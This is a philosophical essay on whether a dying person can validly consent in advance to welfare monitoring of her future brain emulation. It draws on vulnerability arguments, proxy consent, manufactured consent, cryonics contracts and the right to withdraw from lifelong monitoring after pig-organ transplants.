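Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that an emulation would be at other people's mercy to an extraordinary degree. The argument starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if they need something to flourish, only the other person can provide it, and that person is free to withhold it. Vulnerability falls if there are more independent suppliers, if the thing matters less, or if rules limit the supplier's discretion. An emulation needs a computer to exist, and anyone with access to that computer could erase, alter or secretly copy it.

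Chomanski argues that adults choose the vulnerability that comes with falling in love or boarding a plane, whereas an emulation can't accept or reject its vulnerability before it exists. It would be as dependent as a very small child, perhaps for its whole existence, while having the mind of an adult.

Ana did choose to be scanned, so this part of the argument is weaker if she survives as the emulation. She still has reason to worry about who will run her. McKenzie and colleagues point out that people who expect the emulation to be them may be more alarmed by the danger of it being run by someone who doesn't have its best interests at heart.

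Chomanski does not conclude that creating emulations is always wrong. Suppose a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but would also implant a device that lets a man called Balthasar change the child's personality or kill the child at will. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible to accept the offer if Balthasar and everyone else could be relied on to act justly, but wrong if people were reliably cruel. In the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions can stop people like Balthasar from abusing their power.

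The obvious institutions would license the creators of emulations, monitor them and punish abuse. Chomanski doubts that they would work well, because the officials would be no more virtuous than the creators. Interest groups might capture the licensing system. Several studies found that mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that review boards protect research subjects. The lack of evidence about review boards is a problem for Rothblatt's second route, which relies on such a board to act in the mindclone's interests.

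Chomanski is more hopeful about competition. If emulations could earn money, they could pay an agency to protect them and switch to another if it did a bad job. Rival agencies would have a reason to monitor emulations' welfare closely, since any poorly protected emulation would be a potential customer. Emulations might also choose which country to belong to, and countries would compete for their taxes. In a footnote, Chomanski adds that if people survive the procedure, they could sign up with an agency beforehand, which is close to what Ana does.

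This scheme's best feature is that the emulation hires its own monitor, so nobody has to consent for it. But the scheme would work worst for the emulations that most need protection. An emulation in constant agony couldn't compare agencies, and an operator could prevent an emulation from hiring one by blocking its messages. Copying is also a problem, because an agency would need to know whether a copied customer counted as one customer or two. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg asks whether a contract would apply to both copies if someone copied one of the parties.

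Animal emulations can't sign contracts, so Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages. That might also help a human emulation that could no longer speak for itself. But the outsiders would need evidence, and welfare monitoring might be the only source.

### Is Ana like a parent, a proxy or a stranger?

Parents have authority over a child mainly because the child can't yet judge what is good for it, and their authority shrinks as the child's judgement improves. They decide almost everything for a baby and much less for a fifteen-year-old. In England, the *Gillick* case of 1985 established that a child under 16 who understands a proposed treatment well enough can consent to it without a parent.

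Chomanski's comparison with small children concerns their dependence, not their judgement. An emulation may depend on others as much as a baby does and still reason as well as Ana did. Its dependence gives others a duty to protect it but no right to overrule it. If Ana has a parent's authority over a faithful emulation, that authority would end almost as soon as the emulation woke up.

Ana would also be an unusual parent, because she would be dead. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) uses fatherhood as a partial analogy for an emulation's identity, and notes that being a father can mean a biological relation or a role. Ana's relation to the emulation would be extremely close, since it would have her brain's structure, but she couldn't take on the role. She wouldn't be there when it was frightened, and if her decision was a mistake, she couldn't realize this and change her mind.

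A parent who dies before conception is a better comparison. *Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* compares such parents to people who have had themselves frozen in the hope of revival. Three things link the dead parent to the child: a genetic relationship, consent to the conception and an agreement to support the child. The frozen person has likewise consented to revival and arranged for support. Such an agreement gives the child a claim to support but doesn't let the dead parent choose the child's doctors twenty years later. By the same reasoning, Ana could pay for monitoring and require the company to offer it, but she couldn't permanently accept it on the emulation's behalf.

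Ana might be more useful as a source of evidence for a proxy. Proxies usually try to decide as the patient would have, or in the patient's best interests if nobody knows. A new person normally has no earlier wishes to consult, but this one would wake with settled values, nearly all of them Ana's. A proxy could learn far more about the emulation from her writing than any parent knows about a newborn. She could also nominate her sister as guardian, as parents do in a will, and a court could reject the choice if the sister was unsuitable.

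Some writers describe the signer as more like a donor. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) refers to a "mental donor" and suggests that the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of principles for medical research, would arguably cover research on an emulation because it is identifiable human data. A donor can agree to the use of her data. But if the emulation can suffer, treating it as Ana's data leaves out its own agreement, which matters most. If it is a new person and nobody accepts the parental analogy, Ana has no more authority to consent for it than a stranger, even though she knows it very well.

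Ana's interests could also conflict with the emulation's. She may care so much about being run at all that she accepts any terms the company offers. If she expects to survive as the emulation, she might take risks that people are allowed to take with their own lives but not with a child's. She might even forbid monitoring for her own sake, because the emulation will remember her secrets and her friends'. The company could offer a discount if she also agreed to research on the emulation, which would save her estate money but leave the emulation to bear any harm from the research.

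Her wishes should still count, but someone else should check them. The company's staff would be a bad choice of guardian for the emulation because their careers depend on its success. Similarly, Feygin and colleagues would bar researchers and their relatives from becoming donors, partly because the team couldn't stay objective about someone they knew.

### When someone manufactures the consent

The emulation's own answer, which has so far looked like the best safeguard, may not be enough to protect it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a mind capable of informed consent should not have to work without it, but they warn that such consent does not reliably protect digital minds, even ones as capable as a human adult. Someone might engineer the consent, or an unusually compliant mind might copy itself until its copies formed a huge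 exploited underclass.

Engineering consent means changing the mind until it agrees. Bradley and Saad describe how a company might reshape Emma so that she would consent to constant surveillance, and object that her consent would rest on earlier deception and brainwashing. An operator could do the same to Ana's emulation by weakening whatever made it value privacy.

A company could get consent from nearly all its emulations without altering any minds, by copying those that agree. Suppose it scans 1,000 people, and 999 of the resulting emulations refuse to give it unrestricted use of their neural data. If the company then makes a million copies of the one that agrees, about 99.9% of its emulations will have consented. Every copy may be sincere. The problem is that the company chose which emulation to copy based on its willingness to consent.

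Bostrom and Shulman therefore want protections that don't depend on consent. They want people to try not to create minds that would probably lead wretched lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist. They also suggest an equivalent of child protection services for digital minds, partly because a firm that creates them for profit may lack a parent's normal sympathy. Welfare monitoring could be part of this, since it might reveal that a digital worker is unhappy even though it says it is happy.

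An operator could manufacture refusals in the same way. If an emulation's objection always ended the monitoring, a company with something to hide would have an incentive to copy the minds that object. That is a strong reason to check where a refusal came from.

The check should start with the operator's records of edits and copies, which inspectors can examine without looking into anyone's mind. If the records show no interference, the refusal is the emulation's own. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. Inspectors could similarly run the emulation's original scan and ask whether it refuses too. But that would create another person who needs protection, and a disagreement between the two wouldn't prove tampering, since people change their minds.

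### What a proxy can authorise

A parent can agree to a blood test for a sick baby, but not to putting the baby to work. Bradley and Saad point out that doctors need much stronger evidence of a patient's own consent before taking a kidney for a stranger than before giving routine treatment. The standard should be at least as high when somebody else consents, because a proxy doesn't suffer the harm the decision may cause.

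Welfare monitoring is easier to authorise because it benefits the emulation, but it is also harder to postpone. Work and most experiments can wait until the emulation can answer for itself, and little is lost if it then says no. Detecting severe pain in the first minutes after waking can't wait, because an emulation in that state may be unable to ask for help. A guardian could reasonably allow monitoring from the first moment and ask the emulation about it once it is calm.

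This reasoning applies only if the monitoring is for the emulation's benefit. Emma's company watches her thoughts to find out whether she is dangerous, usually without telling her. That may be important for everyone else, but a guardian couldn't approve it as care for Emma. The same recordings could be used for both welfare and safety, or to help a company find out which moods make an emulation most productive, so the guardian should specify who may use the data and for what.

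The guardian could also limit what information leaves the computer. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that has full access to a machine, reports whether a crime is taking place and discards its memories of the inspection. A similar inspector could report only whether the emulation was in distress. If the inspector were conscious, someone would also have to ask whether it consented to losing its memories after each inspection.

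The first welfare monitors would be partly experimental, because nobody will have tested a distress score on an emulation before. A guardian who approves one is agreeing to an unproven instrument as well as to care. That is a good reason to start with readings alone and to require separate approval before anyone alters the emulation in response to them. Rothblatt's sleep-mode falls between taking readings and altering the emulation. A short pause that preserves the emulation's state does little harm if the score is wrong, but a guardian who allows one should also specify who must wake the emulation and when.

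## Can consent given before the scan be informed and free?

Even if Ana has the standing to consent to the monitoring of her emulation, her signature may not amount to valid consent. Besides decision-making capacity, lawyers and ethicists usually look for four things: someone gave her the relevant information (disclosure), she understood it (understanding), nobody forced or manipulated her (voluntariness), and what happens later is what she agreed to (specificity). Illness and painkillers can impair a dying person's capacity, so a clinician should assess Ana's on the day she signs. This section assumes that she has capacity.

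### What anyone could tell Ana

Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician did not warn her that, because she had diabetes, there was a 9–10% risk of her baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would probably consider significant. By that standard, the independent body should tell Ana at least:

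- which neural states it will read, how often, and whether it will keep the recordings or only the distress score;
- who will see the results, who pays those people and who can dismiss them;
- how often the score is likely to be wrong, or that nobody knows;
- what will happen after an alarm, which under her present clause is nothing beyond more reading;
- what will happen if the body closes, or if the operator moves the emulation to another country.

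The body can answer these questions because it decides most of the answers. Other things matter just as much to Ana, but nobody could tell her about them.

A person consenting before the scan cannot know how being monitored would feel, because there is no emulation to ask. Reading a computer's memory need not change the simulation, so the emulation might feel nothing. But it would know that someone was reading its states, and it might start to censor its own thoughts. Nobody can say how long the monitoring would last either, since an emulation could run for as long as somebody pays for the computer.

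A person consenting before the scan will find it hardest to predict what future software could infer from the same recordings. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a program on photographs of the retina, many of them from volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The program could tell men from women with high accuracy, which eye doctors can't do from such pictures. Probably few of the volunteers expected this. Voltages stored to calculate a distress score might likewise reveal, decades later, what the emulation was thinking about.

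Other people may also want the data. After bad publicity in 2018, the American brain preservation company Nectome recruited Anders Sandberg to set up an ethics board. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance*, one issue was what to do if a government demanded access to someone's preserved memories.

Feygin and colleagues accept that nobody can give the first volunteers for emulation a complete list of risks, because nobody knows how others will use the results. Consent is still possible. The first people to take a new drug can't know its side effects either, and their consent is valid if the researchers admit this. But they can drop out when they start to feel ill, and Ana can't, because she will be dead before the emulation exists.

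She could also misunderstand what the body does tell her. In the early 1980s, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues found that patients in psychiatric trials often believed their doctors had chosen the best treatment for them, when researchers had assigned it at random. Ana could similarly assume that "monitoring" means somebody will end any suffering it detects. The body could check by asking her to explain in her own words what happens after an alarm. If she says that someone will stop the pain, she has misunderstood the clause and may want a different one.

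### Agreeing to something nobody has experienced

Ana might learn every available fact and still not know what she was choosing. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks whether you could rationally choose to become a vampire. In Paul's example, your friends have all done it and love it, but they say a human can't understand what it is like. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what you care about most. Paul argues that becoming a parent is often both.

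People usually choose between options by asking how good or bad each would be for them and how likely it is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Ana's emulation will suffer badly in a way that only monitoring would reveal, and that somebody would then help. If the badness of that suffering is 100, monitoring is worth 5 to the emulation on average, so it is worthwhile if the badness of living under it is 2 but not if it is 20. These numbers are invented, but Ana could at least guess at the risk and the badness of the suffering, since engineers might estimate the risk and she knows what severe pain is like. She can't estimate how bad being watched would be for her emulation.

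Even a lucky guess might not be enough. If waking as an emulation changes what Ana cares about, the emulation may weigh privacy against pain differently than she did, and it is unclear whose weighting should decide. Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. That could be a good reason for Ana to have the scan, but it is a poor reason to stop the emulation from acting on what it discovers.

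In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (2020), Emily Walsh argues that dementia is a transformative experience, that the new preferences it produces are legitimate, and that we should therefore have less confidence in directives. Govind Persad replied the same year that the reasons to honour many directives still hold after the transformation. A directive need not rest on a forecast of feelings, which supports Persad's view. Someone who refuses to be kept alive with dementia because she wants her savings to go to her grandchildren doesn't need to know what dementia is like. Similarly, if Ana signs because she thinks it wrong to create a mind that could suffer unnoticed, her ignorance of how monitoring feels undermines her consent less.

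A broader reply is that people often give valid consent to things they have never experienced, such as having a first general anaesthetic, giving a kidney to a brother or joining the army. If inexperience made consent invalid, nobody could validly consent to anything for the first time. Paul's argument is about whether such choices can be rational in a particular sense, but a patient can choose badly and still give valid consent, and a surgeon who operates with that consent does not wrong them.

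This reply seems right, but someone facing an ordinary first experience can ask people who have been through it, and the experience tends either to end soon, like an anaesthetic, or to leave some way out. Ana has nobody to ask, and her clause has no end date and no way out. Her inexperience doesn't make her consent worthless, but it is a reason to treat it as provisional until somebody knows what the monitoring is like.

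P, who has been manic and detained many times, is much better placed than Ana to give informed consent. Ana is more like someone who has never been manic but signs a self-binding directive because the illness runs in her family. P's true counterpart would be an emulation that had lived both with and without monitoring and then wrote instructions for its own future crises.

Ana could make up for some of her inexperience. Nectome, which Song founded, asks its clients about revival, and one option is to allow destructive uploading only after 1,000 other people have done it "and liked it" (Song, 2026, *Less Dead*). Ana could set a similar condition for continuous monitoring, although satisfied emulations would be weak evidence if the operator had chosen which ones to keep running. She could also rehearse by wearing a heart monitor for a month and letting her sister see her stress levels at any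 time. That wouldn't teach her what it is like to have her mind read, but she might find out that she can't bear being watched.

Feygin and colleagues suggest a training period for volunteers, partly so that people can change their minds in time. They model it on the year of preparation that NASA gave early astronauts. They worry about a donor who regrets the upload but can't have the emulation switched off because ethical rules protect it.

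### Uses that nobody has thought of yet

Biobanks, which store blood samples and health records for research, have long had to ask for consent to studies that nobody has designed yet. One solution is broad consent, in which donors agree to a category of research and a committee checks that each new project falls within it. UK Biobank recruited about half a million people this way between 2006 and 2010. They agreed to health-related research that could continue after they lost capacity or died. They can withdraw to different degrees, from asking for no more contact to forbidding any further use of their data.

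Under broad consent, Ana might permit any method of detecting distress that an independent ethics committee approves. The body could then adopt a better distress score in twenty years' time, when Ana is dead and can't sign for it. She also wouldn't have to judge technical details that will soon be out of date.

The weakness of broad consent is that its categories can be interpreted to cover uses the person didn't expect. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona, gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. The consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders, and researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Arizona State University settled the dispute in 2010 for $700,000. Consent to "detecting distress" could be interpreted just as broadly. A program might distinguish grief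 from physical pain more reliably if it could tell which memory the emulation was recalling, and a committee might then approve reading memories as a way to detect distress.

Ana could reduce this risk by requiring the monitoring body to delete the raw recordings within a day and store only the score. Future software would then have little to analyse, however a later committee interpreted the wording. But nobody could recheck an old alarm with a better method.

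A deeper difference between Ana and a biobank donor is that the monitoring starts only after Ana dies, and the mind it might harm does not exist until then. Once a donor has died, research on her samples can no longer hurt her, though it may affect her relatives. Broad consent is acceptable in biobanks partly because the donor risks little and can withdraw. The case for it is weaker when the monitoring is continuous and the person affected did not sign, or at least cannot yet object.

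Dynamic consent lets participants use an online interface to learn about new studies, decide about each one and change earlier decisions. Jane Kaye and colleagues described it in a 2015 paper, *Dynamic consent*. Critics worry that people will tire of the requests or click through them without thinking.

Ana can only ask the body to put such requests to her emulation. This would deal with unknown uses better than any wording she could write, since the emulation could look at a new tool and decide whether to accept it. But the consent would then come from the emulation rather than from Ana. The body would also have to space the requests according to the emulation's sense of time.

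If a biobank donor doesn't reply, researchers can leave her data out of the new study without harming her. But an emulation that doesn't reply may be too distressed to answer, and ending the monitoring would then be the worst response. Ana could therefore use both kinds of consent. She could give broad consent to a simple alarm, which would keep running if the emulation fell silent, and leave all other monitoring off until the emulation agreed to it.

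### Monitoring as a condition of the scan

Now suppose that Ana has weeks to live, and the only company that can scan her refuses unless she accepts monitoring. She signs because otherwise she will die without being scanned.

Ana's desperation doesn't make her signature involuntary. A patient with a burst appendix has no good alternative to surgery, but we still treat her consent as valid. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing them with what would otherwise happen. Roughly, a threat leaves a person worse off if she refuses, while an offer gives her an option she didn't have. The company did not cause Ana's illness, and if she refuses, she is no worse off than if the company had never existed.

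An offer can still exploit her. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for an operation to save a woman's child if she becomes his mistress. She may be better off accepting, but he is using her emergency to get something he should not ask for. Alan Wertheimer argued that such deals can be unfair even when they are voluntary and benefit both sides. He proposed comparing their terms with those that people would accept in a competitive market.

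A welfare alarm probably passes this test. A surgeon may refuse to operate on a patient who won't have her heart rate monitored under anaesthetic, and would do so even if there were ten other surgeons in town. A company that might create a suffering mind has a similar reason to refuse to run it unobserved. The condition is fair if it serves the emulation, goes no further than that purpose requires and brings the company no separate profit. A demand for the right to sell the emulation's neural data would fail, because Ana would go elsewhere if she could. A demand to continue monitoring long after the early period when faults are most likely would also fail, just as a surgeon has no reason to keep the heart monitor on once the patient has recovered.

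Timing can turn an offer into a threat. If Ana has already paid for a scan and the company adds the condition a week before she dies, it is threatening to withhold something she is entitled to. Cryonics contracts can allow late changes like this. Alcor, an Arizona organisation, may change its agreement with a member at its sole discretion on thirty days' written notice, under its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*. A healthy member who disliked the change could leave, but one who was dying might not have time to make other arrangements.

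Nectome's plans show how little time clients may have to consider their consent. Song says the company's procedure must start within twelve minutes of death, so clients must be terminally ill and die with medical assistance on a planned date. In *Nectome*, Harms reports on a visit to the company in March 2026, before it had preserved any client. Harms says clients will complete the paperwork and give interviews during a stay of up to two nights at the centre where they will die. One interview will check that they understand the plan and can consent to it. By then they will have travelled to Oregon, and their families will have gathered to say goodbye. If a monitoring clause first came up at that stage, few people would feel able to refuse it.

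Cost also puts pressure on consent. Nectome's standard price is $250,000, and Harms suggests that people who can't afford it might volunteer for experiments instead, perhaps including early attempts at revival. Harms says the company intends to treat these volunteers with care, but the people who agree to the riskiest monitoring might still mostly be those who couldn't afford the standard price.

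Relatives may also press people to be preserved once the technology seems to work, as Cerullo (2016) concedes in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*. Cerullo replies that this hardly counts against the technology, and that we already respect patients who refuse effective treatment. That is a reasonable answer about preservation itself, but it doesn't help someone who wants to be scanned, dislikes the terms, and has children begging her to sign anything that will bring her back. Ana should be able to discuss the clause with someone who doesn't care whether she accepts it.

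### What people sign now

Several hundred people worldwide have chosen preservation and thousands more have signed up, according to the medical information service epocrates. The documents they sign cover the preservation of the body in much more detail than what might happen afterward.

Members who sign the American Cryonics Society's *Consent for Cryopreservation*, for example, accept a long list of possible injuries, down to the loss of particular fats from cell membranes. They authorise a wide range of procedures, including cloning and the transplant of their nervous system into another body, but the form does not mention emulation. The society may attempt revival when it judges this feasible and in the member's best interests.

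In one clause close to Ana's subject, members accept that technology used in their revival "may allow access to personal memories", and that they may suffer embarrassment, legal action or loss of privacy as a result. Nobody could use this clause to justify monitoring, because accepting a risk does not give anyone permission to cause the harm. A patient who accepts that surgery may cause an infection, for example, has not allowed anyone to infect her.

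Alcor's members have less say over revival than over storage. The *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum* lets them choose whether to preserve the head or the whole body, what to do if the brain is badly damaged and how confidential their details should be. They can change these choices at any time while alive, but none of them concerns the method of revival. Under the *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement*, Alcor will try to revive a member once it judges in good faith that it can do so satisfactorily and at a practical cost.

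The rules for withdrawing are also written for people who are still alive. To cancel, an Alcor member must personally send a registered letter, with two witnesses who state under penalty of perjury that, as far as they know, the member is competent and under no undue influence. This protects members from relatives who want the money, but an emulation would first have to persuade Alcor that it was the member. In Germany, Tomorrow Biostasis' *Support and research agreement* lets customers leave on three months' notice. It covers the possible "resuscitation/reconstruction of the body and personality", which an operator might stretch to include emulation. Neither organisation's agreement gives a revived person a right to withdraw from anything done to them afterwards.

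This vagueness matters because many people who sign would not count an emulation as survival. *A Copy of the Self* (Fight Aging!, 2016) takes the same view and notes that a preserved person's only defence against being scanned is to have left a lasting request not to be, perhaps on a metal plate under the tongue.

Mindfiles raise the same problem. Rothblatt (2008) held that, once reliable software exists, fairness requires reviving everyone who has deposited a mindfile, as far as resources allow. That would include people who uploaded some photographs and diary entries years ago out of curiosity. Rothblatt's 2014 book *Virtually Human* is about conscious mindclones, but *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists mindclones as available only "in unconscious formats". Someone who signs up for a chatbot today is unlikely to be thinking about the welfare of a mind that can suffer,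 so their agreement can't reasonably count as consent to monitor one.

In Nectome's interviews, the most specific arrangement so far, clients can refuse destructive uploading, or allow it only after a hundred years and only if there is no other way to revive them. They can also ask the company to cremate them if it is about to lose custody of their bodies. These questions concern whether and when to create an emulation. Neither Song nor Harms mentions any questions about how others may treat the emulation once it is running.

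The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Our Vision* proposes making such wishes legally enforceable, including a right to refuse revival in circumstances the person lists beforehand. Ana could use a right like that to forbid anyone to run her emulation unless an independent body can tell whether it is suffering. This would be easier to defend than her present clause because it would take effect before any emulation existed that could object.

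## Can anyone agree to be monitored for life without a right to withdraw?

Ana could try to make her consent permanent by signing a waiver of the right to withdraw, which is an agreement not to revoke it later. Doctors and ethicists have debated such waivers for nearly twenty years because some of them want people who receive pig organs to accept lifelong checks for infection. That debate is the closest real precedent for Ana's waiver, but it wasn't about emulations, so it applies to her only by analogy.

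### Can research subjects give up the right to leave?

The Nuremberg Code, which American judges issued in 1947 at the end of a trial of Nazi doctors, let research subjects end an experiment only if they reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible to them. Later rules dropped that condition. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association last revised in 2024, requires researchers to tell people that they can withdraw their consent at any time without reprisal. American federal regulations also let participants stop at any time. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* (Denner, 2026) quotes official guidance that once someone has withdrawn completely, researchers must stop interacting with them to collect data, including by drawing blood.

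These rules don't explicitly cover whether a participant can waive the right to withdraw. American regulations forbid "exculpatory language" that makes subjects give up their legal rights, but the ban is mainly aimed at clauses that protect researchers from lawsuits. Lawyers could disagree about whether it also applies to a promise not to withdraw.

The philosopher Eric Chwang argued in 2008 that people can sometimes waive the right to withdraw from research. We normally let adults give up their rights, and Chwang thinks it is paternalistic to stop them for their own good. He doubts that research differs enough from other activities to deserve an exception. Sarah Edwards had argued in 2005 that an absolute right to withdraw may fail to respect participants' autonomy, because it treats their agreement as if it committed them to nothing.

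Terrance McConnell defended the opposite view in 2010, that the right to withdraw is inalienable, so nobody can waive it. In the same year, Owen Schaefer and Alan Wertheimer justified the right on the grounds that researchers usually know more about a study than participants do, the risks are uncertain, and participants can't hedge. An investor can reduce risk by putting in less money, which isn't possible with a procedure like a heart transplant that can't be done in part. These reasons also count against a waiver, since people would have to give up the right before learning things that might make them want to use it.

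A waiver of the right to withdraw could make participants answerable for leaving, for example by requiring them to repay some of the costs. It could also allow researchers to continue even if participants want to leave, which in a medical trial could mean holding someone down to take their blood. Chwang's argument supports the first kind of waiver much better than the second. When the soprano Johanna Wagner agreed to sing for a theatre, she gave up some of her freedom without giving anyone permission to force her to perform. In 1852, an English court forbade her to sing for a rival theatre, but accepted that it could not make her sing for the one that had hired her.

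### What pig-organ recipients agree to

Xenotransplantation is the transplanting of live animal cells, tissues or organs into people. Its main danger to the public is that a virus might pass from the transplant to the patient, adapt to humans and spread. Patients take drugs that weaken their immune systems, which could give a virus more time to adapt.

Porcine endogenous retroviruses cause the most concern because they are part of every pig's DNA, so clean farming can't remove them. In the laboratory, they infect some human cells. The U.S. Public Health Service's *PHS Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* (2001) notes that human serum can destroy these viruses, but that they resist it after a single passage through human cells. In October 1997, American regulators halted all trials that used pig tissue until the sponsors had developed tests for the viruses.

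*Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports no documented human infection with these retroviruses so far, and gene editing can now inactivate them in the pigs. A different pig virus reached the first person to receive a pig heart, in 2022, and contributed to his death. Denner blames an inappropriate screening method, since better tests had existed for years. That virus doesn't infect human cells, so it was no threat to anyone else, but the case shows that screening can miss a virus.

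The Public Health Service guideline recommends that doctors tell patients to expect regular examinations and to give samples for storage, possibly for life. Patients should report any serious unexplained illness in themselves or their close contacts, tell the researchers when they move house, never give blood, and warn current and future sexual partners about the risk. The guideline also stresses the importance of a complete autopsy when they die.

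All this applies even if the body rejects the organ or surgeons remove it. By then an infection may already have spread beyond the organ, and it may take years to cause symptoms. Pig cells can also leave the organ and settle elsewhere. According to the guideline, people who had received baboon livers had baboon cells carrying several viruses in different parts of their bodies.

The guideline recommends this surveillance but does not legally oblige any patient to accept it. The same is true of *Source Animal, Product, Preclinical, and Clinical Issues Concerning the Use of Xenotransplantation* (2016), final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that is still in force. A 2025 Federal Register notice also says that the older guideline "recommends" keeping certain samples and records for 50 years. Companies need the FDA's permission to run a trial, and it can refuse a plan without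 adequate follow-up, but it has no similar power over a patient who goes home and stops answering the phone.

### The debate over an explicit waiver

*Informed Consent in Clinical Research Involving Xenotransplantation* (2004), a draft report for the US health department by the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Xenotransplantation, was an early official attempt to deal with this problem. The committee conceded that lifelong monitoring seemed to conflict with the right to withdraw. Its model consent form said that participants could stop at any time without penalty, but also that they would have continuing responsibilities once they had the organ. Researchers would turn away anyone who seemed unwilling to accept those responsibilities.

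In *Clinical Trials of Xenotransplantation* (2007), the doctors Monique Spillman and Robert Sade argued that compulsory lifelong surveillance effectively abolishes the right to withdraw, so the consent form should require participants to waive that right explicitly. Otherwise, people would agree to something irrevocable without being told that it was. Spillman and Sade modelled the waiver on the Ulysses contract from psychiatry.

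Denner quotes Rothblatt, whose company United Therapeutics is testing pig kidneys in patients, as calling Ulysses contracts a kind of "non-withdrawable informed consents" to infection control. She takes a very different approach to software minds, proposing to ask for their consent at regular intervals.

Spillman and Sade are right that if patients can't withdraw, someone should tell them beforehand. But they say that federal regulations require lifelong surveillance, whereas the official documents only recommend it. The advisory committee thought that a recipient with no symptoms probably could not be forced to comply. Telling patients on a consent form that they could not withdraw would therefore mislead them too.

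Bobier, Rodger and Hurst (2023), in *Xenotransplantation and Lifelong Monitoring*, point out that a patient may sincerely consent to lifelong monitoring and still stop attending five years later. A waiver of the right to withdraw would therefore have to be legally enforceable, and they find no American precedent for compulsory lifelong surveillance of otherwise healthy people.

Authorities have needed evidence of infection to confine someone, as the case of Mary Mallon, a New York cook known as Typhoid Mary, shows. She had no symptoms, but tests found typhoid bacteria in her body, and the city confined her in 1907. It released her in 1910 after she promised to give up cooking. She broke the promise, another outbreak followed, and she spent the rest of her life in quarantine. The authorities have no such evidence about a pig-organ recipient who refuses testing, because they would need the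 tests to get it.

Bobier, Hurst, Rodger and Omelianchuk present the problem as a dilemma in *Xenograft recipients and the right to withdraw from a clinical trial* (2024). If xenograft trials are safe only when participants waive the right to withdraw, the ethical and legal obstacles may make the trials unjustifiable, but if participants keep the right, the trials may pose a significant risk to the public.

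This dilemma becomes more serious as the risk grows. Suppose 1,000 people receive pig organs, one of them carries a contagious infection without symptoms, and 50 drop out of monitoring at random. There is a 5% chance that the carrier is among those 50. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A 5% chance might be tolerable if the result were one extra infection, but it would not be if the result were a pandemic.

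Hurst and other colleagues also argued in 2024 that Ulysses contracts are the wrong model for xenotransplantation. The obvious reason, which Denner gives, is that recipients, unlike P, don't expect a period of impaired judgement. A recipient who decides after ten years that she has had enough blood tests can weigh that decision well, and she knows more about the tests than she did when she signed.

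In *Clinical Trials of Xenotransplantation and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Spillman and Sade (2025) still think a Ulysses contract might be a reasonable model. But they now call the lifelong requirement "onerous" and want regular reviews that could shorten it if the evidence allows.

A month later, the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, published the clearest rejection of the waiver. *Recommendations for First-in-Human Pig Kidney Xenotransplant Clinical Trials* (Maschke, Gusmano and Gordon, 2025) draws on interviews with 28 transplant candidates, 28 transplant experts and 23 research ethics specialists, and on a survey of 142 candidates. It recommends that researchers tell participants exactly how long the monitoring will last and that enrolling means agreeing to it, but still let them withdraw later and decline further monitoring. If those who withdraw develop suspicious symptoms,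 ordinary public health measures can follow.

This recommendation preserves the right to withdraw, but it doesn't remove the risk that led people to propose the waiver. An infection that spreads before it causes symptoms could reach other people while everyone waited for signs of illness. Maschke and colleagues in effect accept that risk, which is easier after years without a documented case.

In April 2026, Denner denied that there is a dilemma. Every transplant patient needs lifelong drugs and check-ups to keep the organ working, whether it came from a pig or a human. Doctors can look for infections at the same check-ups. A patient who abandoned treatment would lose the organ and die, and so would no longer endanger anyone.

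This is plausible for someone who depends on a pig heart, but not for everyone with a pig kidney. In April 2025, surgeons removed the pig kidney of Towana Looney, an Alabama woman, after 130 days, and she went back to dialysis. Someone in her position can live for years without transplant drugs, though doctors would still monitor her under the official guidance. Patients might also keep every appointment that protects the organ but refuse to let researchers store their blood for 50 years. The waiver was meant for monitoring that patients don't need for their own care, which Denner's argument doesn't cover.

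Hawthorne and colleagues published the consensus of the International Xenotransplantation Association in August 2026, after consulting about forty specialists from fourteen countries. They call long-term monitoring a "non-negotiable" condition of taking part, but they never mention withdrawal, so the document doesn't clearly support a waiver of that right. A hospital can refuse to operate on anyone who won't accept monitoring and still have no right to impose it on a patient who later changes their mind. Hurst, one of the critics of Ulysses contracts, led the group that drafted the ethics section.

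Contorno, Takemoto and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* that Ulysses contracts are especially contested when parents sign on a child's behalf. A baby who received a pig heart might need infection checks for eighty years under an agreement made in the first week of life. They say researchers should seek the child's agreement as the child becomes able to give it, and should ask for the patient's own consent to further research when the patient reaches adulthood.

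### When a recipient refuses follow-up

If a woman's pig kidney has failed and she is back on dialysis but refuses any more infection checks, her doctors should first ask why. She may live four hours from the hospital, or be unable to afford the time off work. Hawthorne and colleagues suggest paying for travel and using remote sampling kits. Contorno and colleagues want the sponsor and the hospital to agree on funding before anyone enrols, so that support continues if the trial closes. By contrast, the advisory committee's model form warned that leaving the study might end financial help with lifetime check-ups, which would make monitoring hardest to continue for the patients most likely to stop.

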